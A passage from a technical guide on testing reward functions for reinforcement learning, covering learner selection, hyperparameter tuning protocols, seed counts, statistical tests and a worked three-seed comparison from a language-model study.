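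Each learner must also be able to solve the task with some reward function. The tester can check this by training it on a few rewards, including the task metric, and keeping it if at least one leads to a good task score. A learner that passes this check should stay in the test even if it fails with the reward that the tester hopes to recommend, because dropping it would hide a failure that the test should find. If people will use a learner that fails with every reward, the tester should report that failure separately.

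### Learners that are too strong or too weak

Suppose three reward functions lead to success rates of 90%, 60% and 20% with a modest learner. A much stronger learner might reach 99%, 98% and 99%, and a much weaker one 2%, 0% and 1%, so only the modest learner's results would make clear which reward function is best.

This is why *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest PPO learner for its robot-arm tasks. Even then, published reward-design methods left room for improvement on only four of the ten tasks: picking and placing an object, pushing an object, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. In a pole-balancing task, every method reached the maximum score. For the harder humanoid tasks, the benchmark uses FastTD3, an algorithm developed for humanoid control.

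A modest learning algorithm reveals differences between reward functions, but the comparison may favour rewards that compensate for the algorithm's weaknesses, as the novelty reward did for the worm-finding bird. Similarly, a reward that performs best with default PPO could be useless to someone with a better algorithm.

If the eventual users have a strong learner, the tester should use that learner and make the measurement more demanding. Two rewards that both end at 99% success may take 200,000 and 900,000 steps to reach it, so the number of steps needed to reach 80% success would separate them. Harder versions of the task may also separate them. If all the rewards still do equally well, the choice between them doesn't matter for those users.

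The tester can check whether a learner is suitable by training it on one reward that clearly works and one that is clearly broken. If the gap between the two scores is no larger than the variation between seeds, tests with that learner won't detect smaller differences. Neither reward should be a candidate, so that the check can't favour one.

Including a learner that reaches nearly the same score with every reward does little harm if the tester averages task scores, because it adds nearly the same amount to each average. It does more harm if the tester averages ranks, because five rewards that all score between 98% and 99% still get ranks from 1 to 5, mostly by luck, and those ranks count as much as the informative ones.

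### Three ways to treat the hyperparameters

As in the example of rewards P and Q, which reward scores higher can depend on whether the tester fixes the hyperparameters, tunes them for each reward or averages over them. To see which protocol suits which users, suppose reward A scores 0.9 at a low learning rate and 0.2 at a high one, while reward B scores 0.6 at the low rate and 0.7 at the high one.

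The simplest protocol trains every reward with the same fixed learners. With one learner, reward A wins at the low rate and reward B at the high rate, so the choice of setting decides the winner. Library defaults may favour rewards that resemble the ones they were tuned on. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that someone probably chose the defaults on a small set of simulated environments, which came with their own rewards.

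A tester could instead look for one setting that works reasonably well with all the candidate rewards. Adkins and colleagues made a similar comparison across tasks, using 625 settings of PPO. One setting was near the top for a running robot but poor for a swimming one, while another was in the top quarter for both. When a tester compares rewards, the choice of setting depends on which candidates are included. If four of five candidates are variations on one design, the setting with the best average will suit that design.

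Every policy must also start from scratch so that the learner is the same for each reward function. Some of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* start each new policy from the best one found so far. This saves training, but it gives reward functions tried later in the search an advantage over earlier ones.

The second protocol tunes the hyperparameters separately for each reward, with equal effort. A then beats B, 0.9 to 0.7. Patterson and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of settings for each side of a comparison. For example, testing six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter matches testing a three-by-two grid for an algorithm with two.

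Tuning effort is harder to equalise for rewards, because designers tune the rewards themselves too. If someone tried 40 versions of reward A before the test and copied reward B from a paper, A has already had 40 rounds of tuning. The plain task metric often gets the least tuning. Patterson and colleagues give a similar example with algorithms, in which DQN with default settings looked much worse than a new algorithm on LunarLander, but improved greatly once they retuned DQN.

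The third protocol draws settings at random from a stated range, uses the same draws for every reward, and averages the scores. If half the range behaves like the low learning rate and half like the high one, B wins by 0.65 to 0.55. The winner depends on the range, so the tester has to report it. Adkins and colleagues object that random sampling doesn't reflect how practitioners tune their algorithms. It is still a reasonable way to model how a reward will perform for strangers who each use it with the settings they already have.

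A single set of scores can cover users who tune a little and users who tune a lot. Suppose a user tries k settings at random and keeps the best. If the tester has measured a reward at H settings and sorted the scores from lowest to highest as x₁ to x_H, that user can expect a score of

$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{H} x_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{H}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{H}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that the best of the k tries is the setting with score xᵢ. For A with two tries, the best score is 0.2 only if both tries use the high learning rate, which happens with probability ¼. The expected score is therefore ¼ × 0.2 + ¾ × 0.9 = 0.725.

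| Settings that the user tries | Expected score with A | Expected score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.856 | 0.694 |

B is better for users who will try only one setting, and A is better for those who will try two or more. The calculation assumes that users can measure task scores accurately enough to recognise the better setting. On a physical robot, they may not be able to try a second setting, which would make B the safer recommendation.

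### Why the best score in a search is too high

Tuning also biases scores upward, because the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than its true value. Suppose a reward has a true score of 60 at every setting, and each measured average has a standard error of 5. The best of 9 averages will be about 67, and the best of 27 about 70. A reward tuned over 27 settings would therefore appear about three points better than an equally good reward tuned over 9.

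The usual remedy is to pick the setting in a first stage, then run it again with new seeds and report only the new runs. Patterson and colleagues call this a reasonable place to start, but note that it discards the first-stage runs and ignores the possibility that the first stage picked the wrong setting. For example, with ten runs per setting in the first stage and 100 in the second, the final score is precise for the chosen setting, but another setting may be better.

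They propose estimating that uncertainty by resampling. If each setting has ten runs, the tester draws ten scores from those runs at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. After doing this for every setting, the tester records the best average, then repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the recorded values shows how uncertain the tuned score is. Each recorded value is still biased upward because it is the best of several noisy averages, so the tester also needs new seeds to remove that bias.

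### Grids and random search

A *grid search* tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. For example, three learning rates, three discount factors and three exploration rates make 27 settings. These three hyperparameters are good ones to start with because each can change how an agent responds to the same reward.

The tester should usually space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. Four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 would then be 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Linear spacing would give about 0.00001, 0.0033, 0.0067 and 0.01, with nothing between 0.00001 and 0.0033. For the discount factor γ, the tester should space 1 − γ logarithmically. The values 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to looking ahead about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, whereas linear spacing would make the middle value about 0.95, or about 20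 steps.

Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting the score against each hyperparameter to check the range tested. If the best score is at either end of the range, the best value may lie outside it, and the tester should widen the range. If the score has a sharp peak, the tester should add values near the peak. When comparing rewards, the tester should make separate plots for each reward, because a range that suits one may exclude the best values for another. The tester should then try any added settings with every reward.

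The scale of a reward function can change which learning rate works best for learners such as DDQN, so a grid centred on the right rate for one candidate reward function may miss the right rate for another. The tester can reduce this problem by rescaling all candidates to have the same largest reward, or by treating the scale as another hyperparameter.

When tuning SAC, Dierkes and colleagues fixed the sum of the reward weights and tuned an overall multiplier separately. In Ant, this gave a score of 8,199, compared with 7,625 when the search set the scale only through the weights. In Humanoid, the difference was not statistically significant.

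A *random search* draws each hyperparameter independently from its range. It has an advantage over a grid search when only one or two hyperparameters matter. Suppose a reward works only if the learning rate is in a certain tenth of the logarithmic range. A 27-point grid tests only three learning rates, so it has about a 30% chance of finding that tenth. A random search with 27 draws tests 27 different learning rates, so its chance is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or 94%.

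The tester can also use random draws to estimate the average score over the range. A grid makes it easier to see what one hyperparameter does, because the tester can compare settings that differ only in that hyperparameter.

### Stopping unpromising runs early

*Multi-fidelity* search saves computation by giving most settings only a short training run. Suppose a tester trains 27 settings for a ninth of the full number of steps, trains the best nine for a third of the steps, and then trains the best three in full. Each round uses as much computation as three full runs, so the search uses the equivalent of nine full runs, instead of the 27 needed to train every setting in full.

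Dierkes and colleagues used a method of this kind called DEHB, which combines Hyperband and differential evolution. Hyperband decides which settings get short runs and which get long ones. Differential evolution proposes new settings from those that have done well, by taking one setting and adding part of the difference between two others. If the learning rates of the three are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, adding half the difference between the last two exponents gives −4 + 0.5 × (−3 + 5) = −3, so the new learning rate is 10⁻³. They scored each setting by its average over three seeds. The search had a total budget of 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC.

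Stopping training early can make a search discard the better reward. Suppose one reward leads to 50% success after a ninth of the training and levels off at 60%, while another leads to 10% at that point and ends at 90%. A search that compares them after the short run keeps the first. Patterson and colleagues report that shortening runs on Atari games also changes the ranking of algorithms dramatically, and they suspect that short runs may favour algorithms that learn aggressively.

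Running a separate search for each reward is safer, because the search then compares settings only with other settings for the same reward. It may still discard a low learning rate that needs more time, but it can't discard every setting for a reward that agents learn from slowly. The tester should then compare the rewards only on full-length runs.

### Tuning the reward and the learner together

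Many reward functions are weighted sums, and a search can tune the weights and hyperparameters together. Dierkes and colleagues recommend this as standard practice because they found that the two depend on each other. Part of their evidence comes from the LunarLander maps, which took 100,000 runs each.

One study mapped how well PPO performed with different combinations of a reward weight and a hyperparameter. It tested three reward weights with the learning rate, the discount factor and λ, which controls how much PPO relies on actual rewards further ahead rather than its own estimates. In some maps, a small change in a weight turned success into failure. The distance weight depended most on the hyperparameters, and its region of good combinations was irregular, so a combination halfway between two good ones could be bad.

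The maps also show which hyperparameters a designer has to retune after changing the reward. The best discount factor and λ changed a lot with the distance weight, while the best learning rate hardly depended on any of the weights. For PPO on LunarLander, a tester could therefore tune the learning rate once and use it for every reward. This may not hold elsewhere, since the rankings in Hungry Thirsty hardly carried over from one learning rate to another.

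Each map keeps all other settings at their defaults. When the researchers later tuned all the settings together, the combinations they found often lay partly outside the good regions of the maps, probably because the other settings had changed too. A designer can use such maps to see whether two settings depend on each other, but not to find the best overall combination.

The table gives the median task scores from the tuning experiments. The separate and joint searches had the same budget. The researchers ran each search five times and retrained each result with ten new seeds. In the fourth column, DEHB chose the hyperparameters while the reward weights were drawn at random. In the Wipe task, a robot arm cleans a table.

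| Task and algorithm | Reward weights only | Hyperparameters only | Both, with random reward weights | Both, with DEHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 287 | 265 | 262 | 234 |
| LunarLander, SAC (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 171 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,013 | 8,049 |
| Ant, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,064 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,112 | 5,433 |
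| Humanoid, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 5,913 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 108 | 132 | 134 | 136 |

The joint search with DEHB was significantly better than both separate searches in four of the seven rows. For SAC on LunarLander and Ant, it did about as well as the better separate search. For PPO on Ant, tuning only the hyperparameters was significantly better, though by less than 1%. The joint search usually needed no extra time, even though it had more numbers to tune. With SAC, it typically matched the better separate search after about a third of its budget.

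The PPO results for LunarLander are the clearest sign in the table of dependence between the weights and the hyperparameters. With the default weights and hyperparameters, the landing time was 273. Tuning the weights alone made it 14 worse, and tuning the hyperparameters alone made it 8 better. Tuning both made it 39 better, far more than the separate results suggest. A designer who tuned only the weights would have concluded that the defaults were as good as possible.

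Optimizing the reward weights with DEHB often made little difference. In five of the seven rows, random weights scored better than DEHB's or within 2% of them. A designer without such a tool can therefore get much of the benefit by drawing weights at random and tuning the hyperparameters properly.

The search must compare results by the task metric. In Dierkes and colleagues' Wipe experiments, the joint search scored 127 on the environment's default reward and tuning the hyperparameters alone scored 134, so judging by that reward would have made the joint search look worse. The default reward can be higher for a policy that leaves some dirt but keeps touching the table than for one that finishes quickly.

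More recent work has also tuned the reward and the hyperparameters together. Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, trained DQN to park a simulated car and used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a model of the scores so far to decide what to try next. They conclude that joint tuning is necessary for this kind of task. Their tuned agent did much better than untuned ones, but that comparison can't show that joint tuning is necessary, because tuning only the reward or only the hyperparameters might have helped too.

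The formula for their reward gives a reason to expect some dependence on the discount factor, γ. One term rewards the car on every step it spends in the parking lane, and another rewards it only as it enters. If the car enters fully and stays there indefinitely, the first term contributes its weight times 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 times its weight at γ = 0.95 and 100 times at γ = 0.99, while the second contributes its weight once. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore makes the reward for staying five times as important relative to the reward for entering.

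*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) instead uses a language model to help find the components of a reward and tunes the hyperparameters at a separate level of the search. The paper reports better rewards and a more efficient search than earlier methods. A two-level search can still match the settings to each set of components, so this approach doesn't necessarily conflict with the case for joint tuning.

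Tuning the reward and hyperparameters jointly can overfit the reward to one learner, which is a drawback when evaluating the reward itself. Dierkes and colleagues warn that users need both the reward settings and the hyperparameters they published to get the best performance. Anyone who wants to recommend the reward on its own has to retest it with learners not used in the search.

### What a full grid costs

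A test needs one run for every combination of reward, algorithm, hyperparameter setting and seed. Five rewards, four algorithms, 27 settings per algorithm and ten seeds make 5 × 4 × 27 × 10 = 5,400 runs. If a run takes six minutes, as it might with a small neural network in Hungry Thirsty, the test takes 540 hours, or more than three weeks on one machine. Most designers can't run larger studies, such as the one in which Adkins and colleagues used 4.3 million runs to compare variants of PPO.

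The tester can first drop any reward that fails the checks before training, which removes 1,080 runs for each one dropped. The tester can then reduce the number of settings or run the test in two stages.

| Design | Runs |
|---|---|
| Full grid | 5,400 |
| Nine random settings per algorithm | 1,800 |
| A default setting, plus two other values of each hyperparameter in turn | 1,400 |
| Nine random settings with three seeds, then the best two rewards with ten new seeds | 1,260 |

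Changing one hyperparameter at a time needs only seven settings per algorithm, but it doesn't test combinations of changes. A reward that works only with both a high discount factor and a high exploration rate would appear to fail.

The two-stage design uses 5 × 4 × 9 × 3 = 540 runs to choose two rewards and 2 × 4 × 9 × 10 = 720 to compare them. It suits a test of average performance, because each reward's average in the first stage comes from 108 runs. It is riskier if the tester wants the best tuned score, because that score depends on single settings with only three runs each. In that case, the tester should keep more than two rewards for the second stage.

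The tester can also use the first stage to drop settings at which every reward function fails, but should keep any setting at which only some fail. Shortening the runs is a worse way to save compute, because it changes the learner and favours reward functions that agents learn from quickly.

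## How many seeds to run and how to compare them

The grid designs that need less compute use three to ten seeds per setting. Whether that is enough depends on how much the task score varies between runs and how small a difference the tester wants to detect.

### What a seed changes

In Hungry Thirsty, the seed affects the starting table, the environment and the agent's random actions. If the agent uses a neural network, the seed also affects its initial weights. Patterson and colleagues distinguish differences between agents at the start from differences in their later experience. Early differences tend to grow, because an agent that finds food by luck in its first episode then collects different experience from one that doesn't.

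A language model usually starts from pretrained weights, but seeds still matter. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set only the starting values of a small group of added weights and the order of the training data, yet the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that people usually quote for a benchmark score.

Repeating a seed doesn't guarantee the same result either, because graphics processors and machine learning libraries add randomness that a seed may not control (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured how much this matters when they trained a model that operates websites to correct specific mistakes. They combined three batches of training data with eight seeds. On the hardest task, the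 batch accounted for 48% of the variance in the results and the seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was variation that neither explained.

Sahu and Pandey also tried taking subsets of one batch instead of collecting new batches. The standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18, but the runs on subsets missed the worst failures. None of these 24 runs scored below 0.10, compared with 3 of 10 runs on new batches. Testing reward functions by training every Hungry Thirsty agent on the same placement of food and water would be the same mistake. Each run should resample everything that will differ between users.

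### Why scores are often skewed or two-peaked

Scores often split into two groups because some agents find the reward and others never do. In an earlier example, the reward arrived only after three specific actions, and an agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 needed 216,000 attempts on average to reach it. If training lasts 216,000 attempts, about 37% of agents never receive the reward and score zero. Agents that find it early may score close to the maximum, so hardly any agent gets the average score.

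Sahu and Pandey saw this pattern when they trained their model to click a particular filter on a job site. Five runs succeeded on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. In a set of ten runs, about 40% of the scores clustered around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. The evidence for two peaks is suggestive at best, since a test for a second peak gave a p-value of 0.07 for those ten runs and 0.38 for five. But a spread from 0% to 86% is a problem even if there is only one peak. In an earlier draft, they had concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that this kind of training couldn't teach the click.

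Limits on the score cause skew. If most runs reach 95% success, no run can be more than 5 points better than that, but a bad run can be 50 points worse.

### The spread of runs and the uncertainty of the mean

The *standard deviation* measures how much individual runs differ. The *standard error* measures how far the average of the runs is likely to be from the average over infinitely many runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.

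Suppose we train ten agents on a reward, and they average 60 steps without hunger, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√10 = 4.7, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean is 60 ± 2.26 × 4.7, or 49 to 71. With 40 agents, the standard deviation would still be about 15, but the interval would shrink to about 55 to 65.

Someone who plans to train one agent and use it should look at the standard deviation, because that agent could easily score 40 or 80. Someone choosing between two rewards for general use should look at the standard error. Training graphs often have a shaded band around the average, which readers can't interpret unless the caption defines it.

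The factor of 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for error in estimating the standard deviation from the same few runs. The factor is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. This allowance is needed because a few runs often understate the spread. If scores are normally distributed, three runs give a standard deviation less than half the true one 22% of the time. If 30% of runs fail completely, three runs include no failure 34% of the time.

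*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. With only three seeds, the intervals for different methods overlapped for most of training. The average relative width of the intervals fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That may be true if the methods' results differ widely, but in three of the environments the interval was still around 30% wide with ten seeds, which is too wide to separate methods that differ by 10%.

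Testing each agent for longer can't remove the variation between seeds. Suppose the true success rates of trained agents have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. Testing each agent on 100 episodes, at a success rate near 50%, adds sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which raises the total standard deviation to about 0.07. Testing on 10,000 episodes lowers the total to about 0.05, but more episodes can't reduce it below that.

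Dropping bad seeds is worse because it makes a reward look better than it is. If a tester trains ten agents and reports the average of the best five, that average is too high by about 0.74 standard deviations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that reporting only the top runs was not uncommon in papers at the time.

### Choosing the number of seeds

A comparison can go wrong by finding a difference that doesn't exist, which is a *false positive*, or by missing one that does. The chance of detecting a real difference is the *power* of the test. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds to control both errors. The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false positive and 80% power. The number of runs for each reward is then

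$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two targets. A difference of one standard deviation requires 16 runs per reward, and a difference of half a standard deviation requires 63. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

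| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per reward to detect a difference of 0.05 | Difference of 0.10 | Difference of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 566 | 142 | 36 |

The formula assumes σ is known, so the smallest run counts it gives are too low. A t-test needs 6 runs where the table lists 4, and 3 where it lists 1. For larger counts, a t-test needs only about one more run than the table lists.

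All three rows are realistic. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found average variances of 0.0025 to 0.0043, or standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07, for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. Sahu and Pandey's clicking tasks had standard deviations of about 0.3, and they calculated that they would need 46 runs of each task to tell apart two tasks whose success rates differed by 0.18.

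With few runs, even the direction of a difference is unreliable. For example, another group published an improvement of 7.7 percentage points for a phone-operating agent. Sahu and Pandey estimated that if those scores varied as much as Sahu and Pandey's own scores, a comparison using one run of each method would rank the worse method higher 33% to 44% of the time, depending on the assumed shape of the distribution. The published result may still be right, since its variance may be much lower.

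With three runs per reward, the chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation is only about 16%. A caption in Verma's book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the book's table correctly lists 16 seeds as the requirement.

Before the main test, the tester can estimate σ from a small pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. An estimate from ten runs is rough, because the true standard deviation could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the pilot suggests 16 runs per reward, the test could actually need anywhere from 8 to 53, so it is sensible to plan for more runs than the formula gives.

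*Pairing* can reduce the number of runs. In Hungry Thirsty, some placements of food and water are much harder than others, so the tester can train one agent on each reward with the same placement and analyse the difference between their scores. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 8 runs per reward instead of 16. Using the same seed number for both rewards doesn't have this benefit with a neural network, because the two agents soon take different actions and then use the random numbers for different things.

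Verma recommends reducing the variance itself. In Verma's example, a model with weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the uncompressed model, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. But a compressed model is a different learner, so a tester should use one only if the eventual users will too.

### Testing a difference between two rewards

For a difference between two averages, the usual choice is *Welch's t-test*, which doesn't assume that both rewards have the same spread. It divides the difference by its standard error:

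$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Suppose ten agents trained on reward A average 60 steps without hunger with a standard deviation of 15, and ten trained on reward B average 45 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference is √(22.5 + 10) = 5.7, so t = 15/5.7 = 2.6. The tester compares this with a t distribution whose *degrees of freedom* reflect how well the runs determine the spread:

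$$\nu = \frac{(22.5 + 10)^2}{22.5^2/9 + 10^2/9} \approx 15.7$$

The p-value is about 0.02, and the 95% interval for the difference is 3 to 27 steps. The separate intervals for A (49 to 71) and B (38 to 52) overlap, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. Because this can happen, Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference when separate intervals overlap. They also advise against labelling results as significant or not significant. The interval for the difference is more useful than the p-value here because it shows that A's advantage could be too small to matter.

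Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated how often different tests find a difference between groups with equal averages. Welch's test coped well with two-peaked scores, because an average over several runs is much closer to a bell curve than the scores themselves. With a skewed distribution for one group and a narrower bell curve for the other, its false positive rate was about 10% instead of 5%, even with many runs. (The paper's printed formula for t leaves out the sample size, so nobody should copy it into code.)

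The *Mann-Whitney test* uses only the order of the scores. It counts how often A scores higher than B across all pairs of one run with A and one run with B. It doesn't compare averages. Suppose A scores 50 in every run, while B scores 60 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. B scores higher in 60% of the pairs, so with enough runs the test will favour B, although B's average is 36. The test also doesn't compare medians unless both distributions have the same shape. When Colas and colleagues compared skewed scores with symmetric ones that had the same median, the test's false positive rate was high and rose with the number of runs.

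The Mann-Whitney test suits the question of which of two rewards is more likely to produce the better agent in a single training run of each. It needs at least four runs per reward, because with three the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10, even if every run with one reward beats every run with the other.

A significance test is not valid if the researcher chose the groups after seeing the scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, researchers ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test averaged over the whole of training gave a p-value of 0.0016, although the groups differed only in their seeds. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits will look significant. A researcher who runs five more seeds after a disappointing result and keeps the better set of five is making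 a similar choice.

### Bootstrap intervals, interquartile means and performance profiles

A *bootstrap* interval uses the kind of resampling already described for tuned scores instead of the t distribution. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resampled averages. The method works for almost any summary, including those with no simple formula for the standard error.

The bootstrap works badly with a few runs, because resampling can't produce scores that the original runs didn't contain. For bell-shaped scores, a bootstrap interval is on average about 37% as wide as the correct one with three runs, about 82% with ten, and about 97% with 50. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per group.

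Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless recommend the bootstrap for 3 to 10 runs. The two recommendations are compatible because they average over many tasks. Five runs on each of 26 Atari games give 130 scores to resample. Their *stratified* bootstrap resamples the runs of each game separately. With three runs per game, they still found the intervals too narrow. Someone testing reward functions can treat each learner as a stratum, but the result then applies only to those learners.

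Agarwal and colleagues prefer to summarize scores with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores. For scores of 0, 5, 40, 44, 48, 52, 55 and 90, it is the average of 40, 44, 48 and 52, which is 46. A single extreme score hardly affects it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to be reliable. In a test with 100 runs of each of five algorithms on the Atari games, they found that a reliable median needed about 50 to 100 runs.

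This resistance to extremes is a drawback when a reward sometimes fails. If reward A scores 60 in six of eight runs and 0 in the other two, its interquartile mean is 60, which is higher than that of reward B, which always scores 50. But A's ordinary average is only 45, and a designer who can train only one agent would probably prefer B. The interquartile mean is suitable when extreme scores come from accidents unrelated to the reward, such as software crashes.

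It also summarizes scores with two peaks poorly. Sahu and Pandey used it for their clicking task and got 0.56, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.81. Hardly any runs score near 0.56, and the interval covers most of the distance between the peaks. The share of runs that fail and the average score of the rest would be more informative.

A *performance profile* compares rewards without a summary statistic. For every score, it plots the share of runs that did better. In the example, 75% of A's runs beat any score below 60, while all of B's runs beat any score below 50 and none beat a higher score. The curves cross at 50, so which reward is better depends on the score the user needs. If one reward's curve is never below the other's and is higher somewhere, that reward is at least as good whatever score the user needs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) calls this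 *stochastic dominance*. A profile from five runs has only five steps, so profiles are most useful with dozens of runs.

### Hoeffding's bound

Booth and colleagues calculated their Hungry Thirsty intervals from *Hoeffding's bound*. If every score lies within a range of width W, the average of n runs has an interval of at least 95% confidence with a half-width of

$$W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

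Hoeffding's interval is wide because the bound holds for any distribution, including the worst case, in which half the runs score the minimum and half the maximum. For ten runs and a range of 0 to 200 steps, its half-width is 86 steps. The t interval for ten runs with a standard deviation of 15 has a half-width of 10.7 steps, and Hoeffding's bound would need about 640 runs to be that narrow. Hoeffding's bound suits tabular agents that train quickly enough for a tester to run them a thousand times, especially if the shape of the score distribution is unknown.

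The bound holds only if the assumed range of scores is right. The 90% intervals that Booth and colleagues published imply a range of about 197,000 steps, both for the 1,000-run Q-learning tests and for the 30-run tests of DDQN and A2C. That is plausible for Q-learning, which trained for 2,000 episodes, because it equals about 99 steps per episode. But DDQN and A2C trained for 5,000 episodes, and DDQN averaged 232,055 with one reward in the original ten runs. If scores can fall anywhere between zero and that average, the range was too small and the 30-run intervals should have been wider.

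### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five reward functions takes ten tests. If all five are equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The tests aren't fully independent, because the pairs share reward functions, but the risk is still far above 5%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs needs a p-value below 0.005. To keep 80% power for a difference of one standard deviation, the tester then needs 27 runs per reward instead of 16. If the tester compares each of four candidates only with the plain task metric, there are four comparisons, and 23 runs per reward are enough.

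*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many false hypotheses. With four comparisons, the tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three differences are significant, while only the first would be under Bonferroni.

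The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the tester looked at, including any that used other metrics or other points in training. It doesn't remove the upward bias in the winning reward function's score, so an unbiased estimate of that score requires new runs.

### A comparison with three seeds

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared two reward functions for a language model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness reward adds 0.3 for a correct decision if cutting the model's written reasoning short would have changed that decision. The aim was to train a model whose reasoning affects its decisions.

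To measure this, they cut the reasoning in half and counted how many decisions changed, then replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler and counted again. Before training, halving the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions and filler changed 40.3%. The gap of 0.126 suggests that the content of the reasoning matters and not just its presence. They trained the model three times on each reward, and got these gaps:

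| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

Mendi and Bent report the same six gaps in two places. The means and standard deviations in the table follow from those gaps.

The faithfulness reward is ahead by 0.056. The standard error is √(0.091²/3 + 0.024²/3) = 0.054, so t = 1.02. With 2.3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.40 and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.27. The result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm.

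A *permutation test* gives a similar answer without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. If the rewards make no difference, any three of the six runs could have been the faithfulness runs. There are 20 ways to choose them, and 10 of these give a difference at least as large as the observed difference, in either direction, so the p-value is 0.50.

With only one model trained per reward, either reward could have come out ahead. Of the nine ways to pair an accuracy run with a faithfulness run, six favour faithfulness (by up to 0.18), two favour accuracy (by up to 0.05), and one is a tie.

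Statistical tests on individual decisions would not have prevented this. Mendi and Bent tested each trained model on many conversations, and all six gaps were significantly different from zero. For the accuracy reward, the gap was significantly positive in the first run (p = 0.02) and significantly negative in the second (p = 0.0015). Each p-value applies to one trained model and is little evidence of what effect the reward would have in another run. Mendi and Bent therefore conclude that a comparison of rewards should use the number of training runs as its sample size, instead of the number of test examples.

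They also conclude that results vary more between runs than between rewards. That is true for the accuracy reward, whose runs span 0.18, but the faithfulness runs span only 0.047, slightly less than the 0.056 difference between the rewards. The faithfulness reward may make training more consistent, but three runs are too few to establish that either.

If the true difference is 0.056 and the variance equals the observed average, a test with 80% power needs about 23 runs per reward. At two to three hours per run, all 46 runs would take about 90 to 140 hours on one machine. The six existing runs had only about a 13% chance of detecting such a difference.

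The gap measures how the model reasons, while a separate task metric measured its decisions. On the task metric, the accuracy reward scored 0.520, and two versions of the faithfulness reward scored 0.549 and 0.500. Without repeated runs for each reward, we can't rank them from these numbers.

### Dividing runs between learners and seeds

A tester who wants to recommend a reward to people with different learners has to decide how many learners to include and how many seeds to give each one. Suppose the tester draws L learners at random from the range of interest and trains each on both rewards with S seeds. The average difference between the rewards then has the variance

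$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{L\,S}$$

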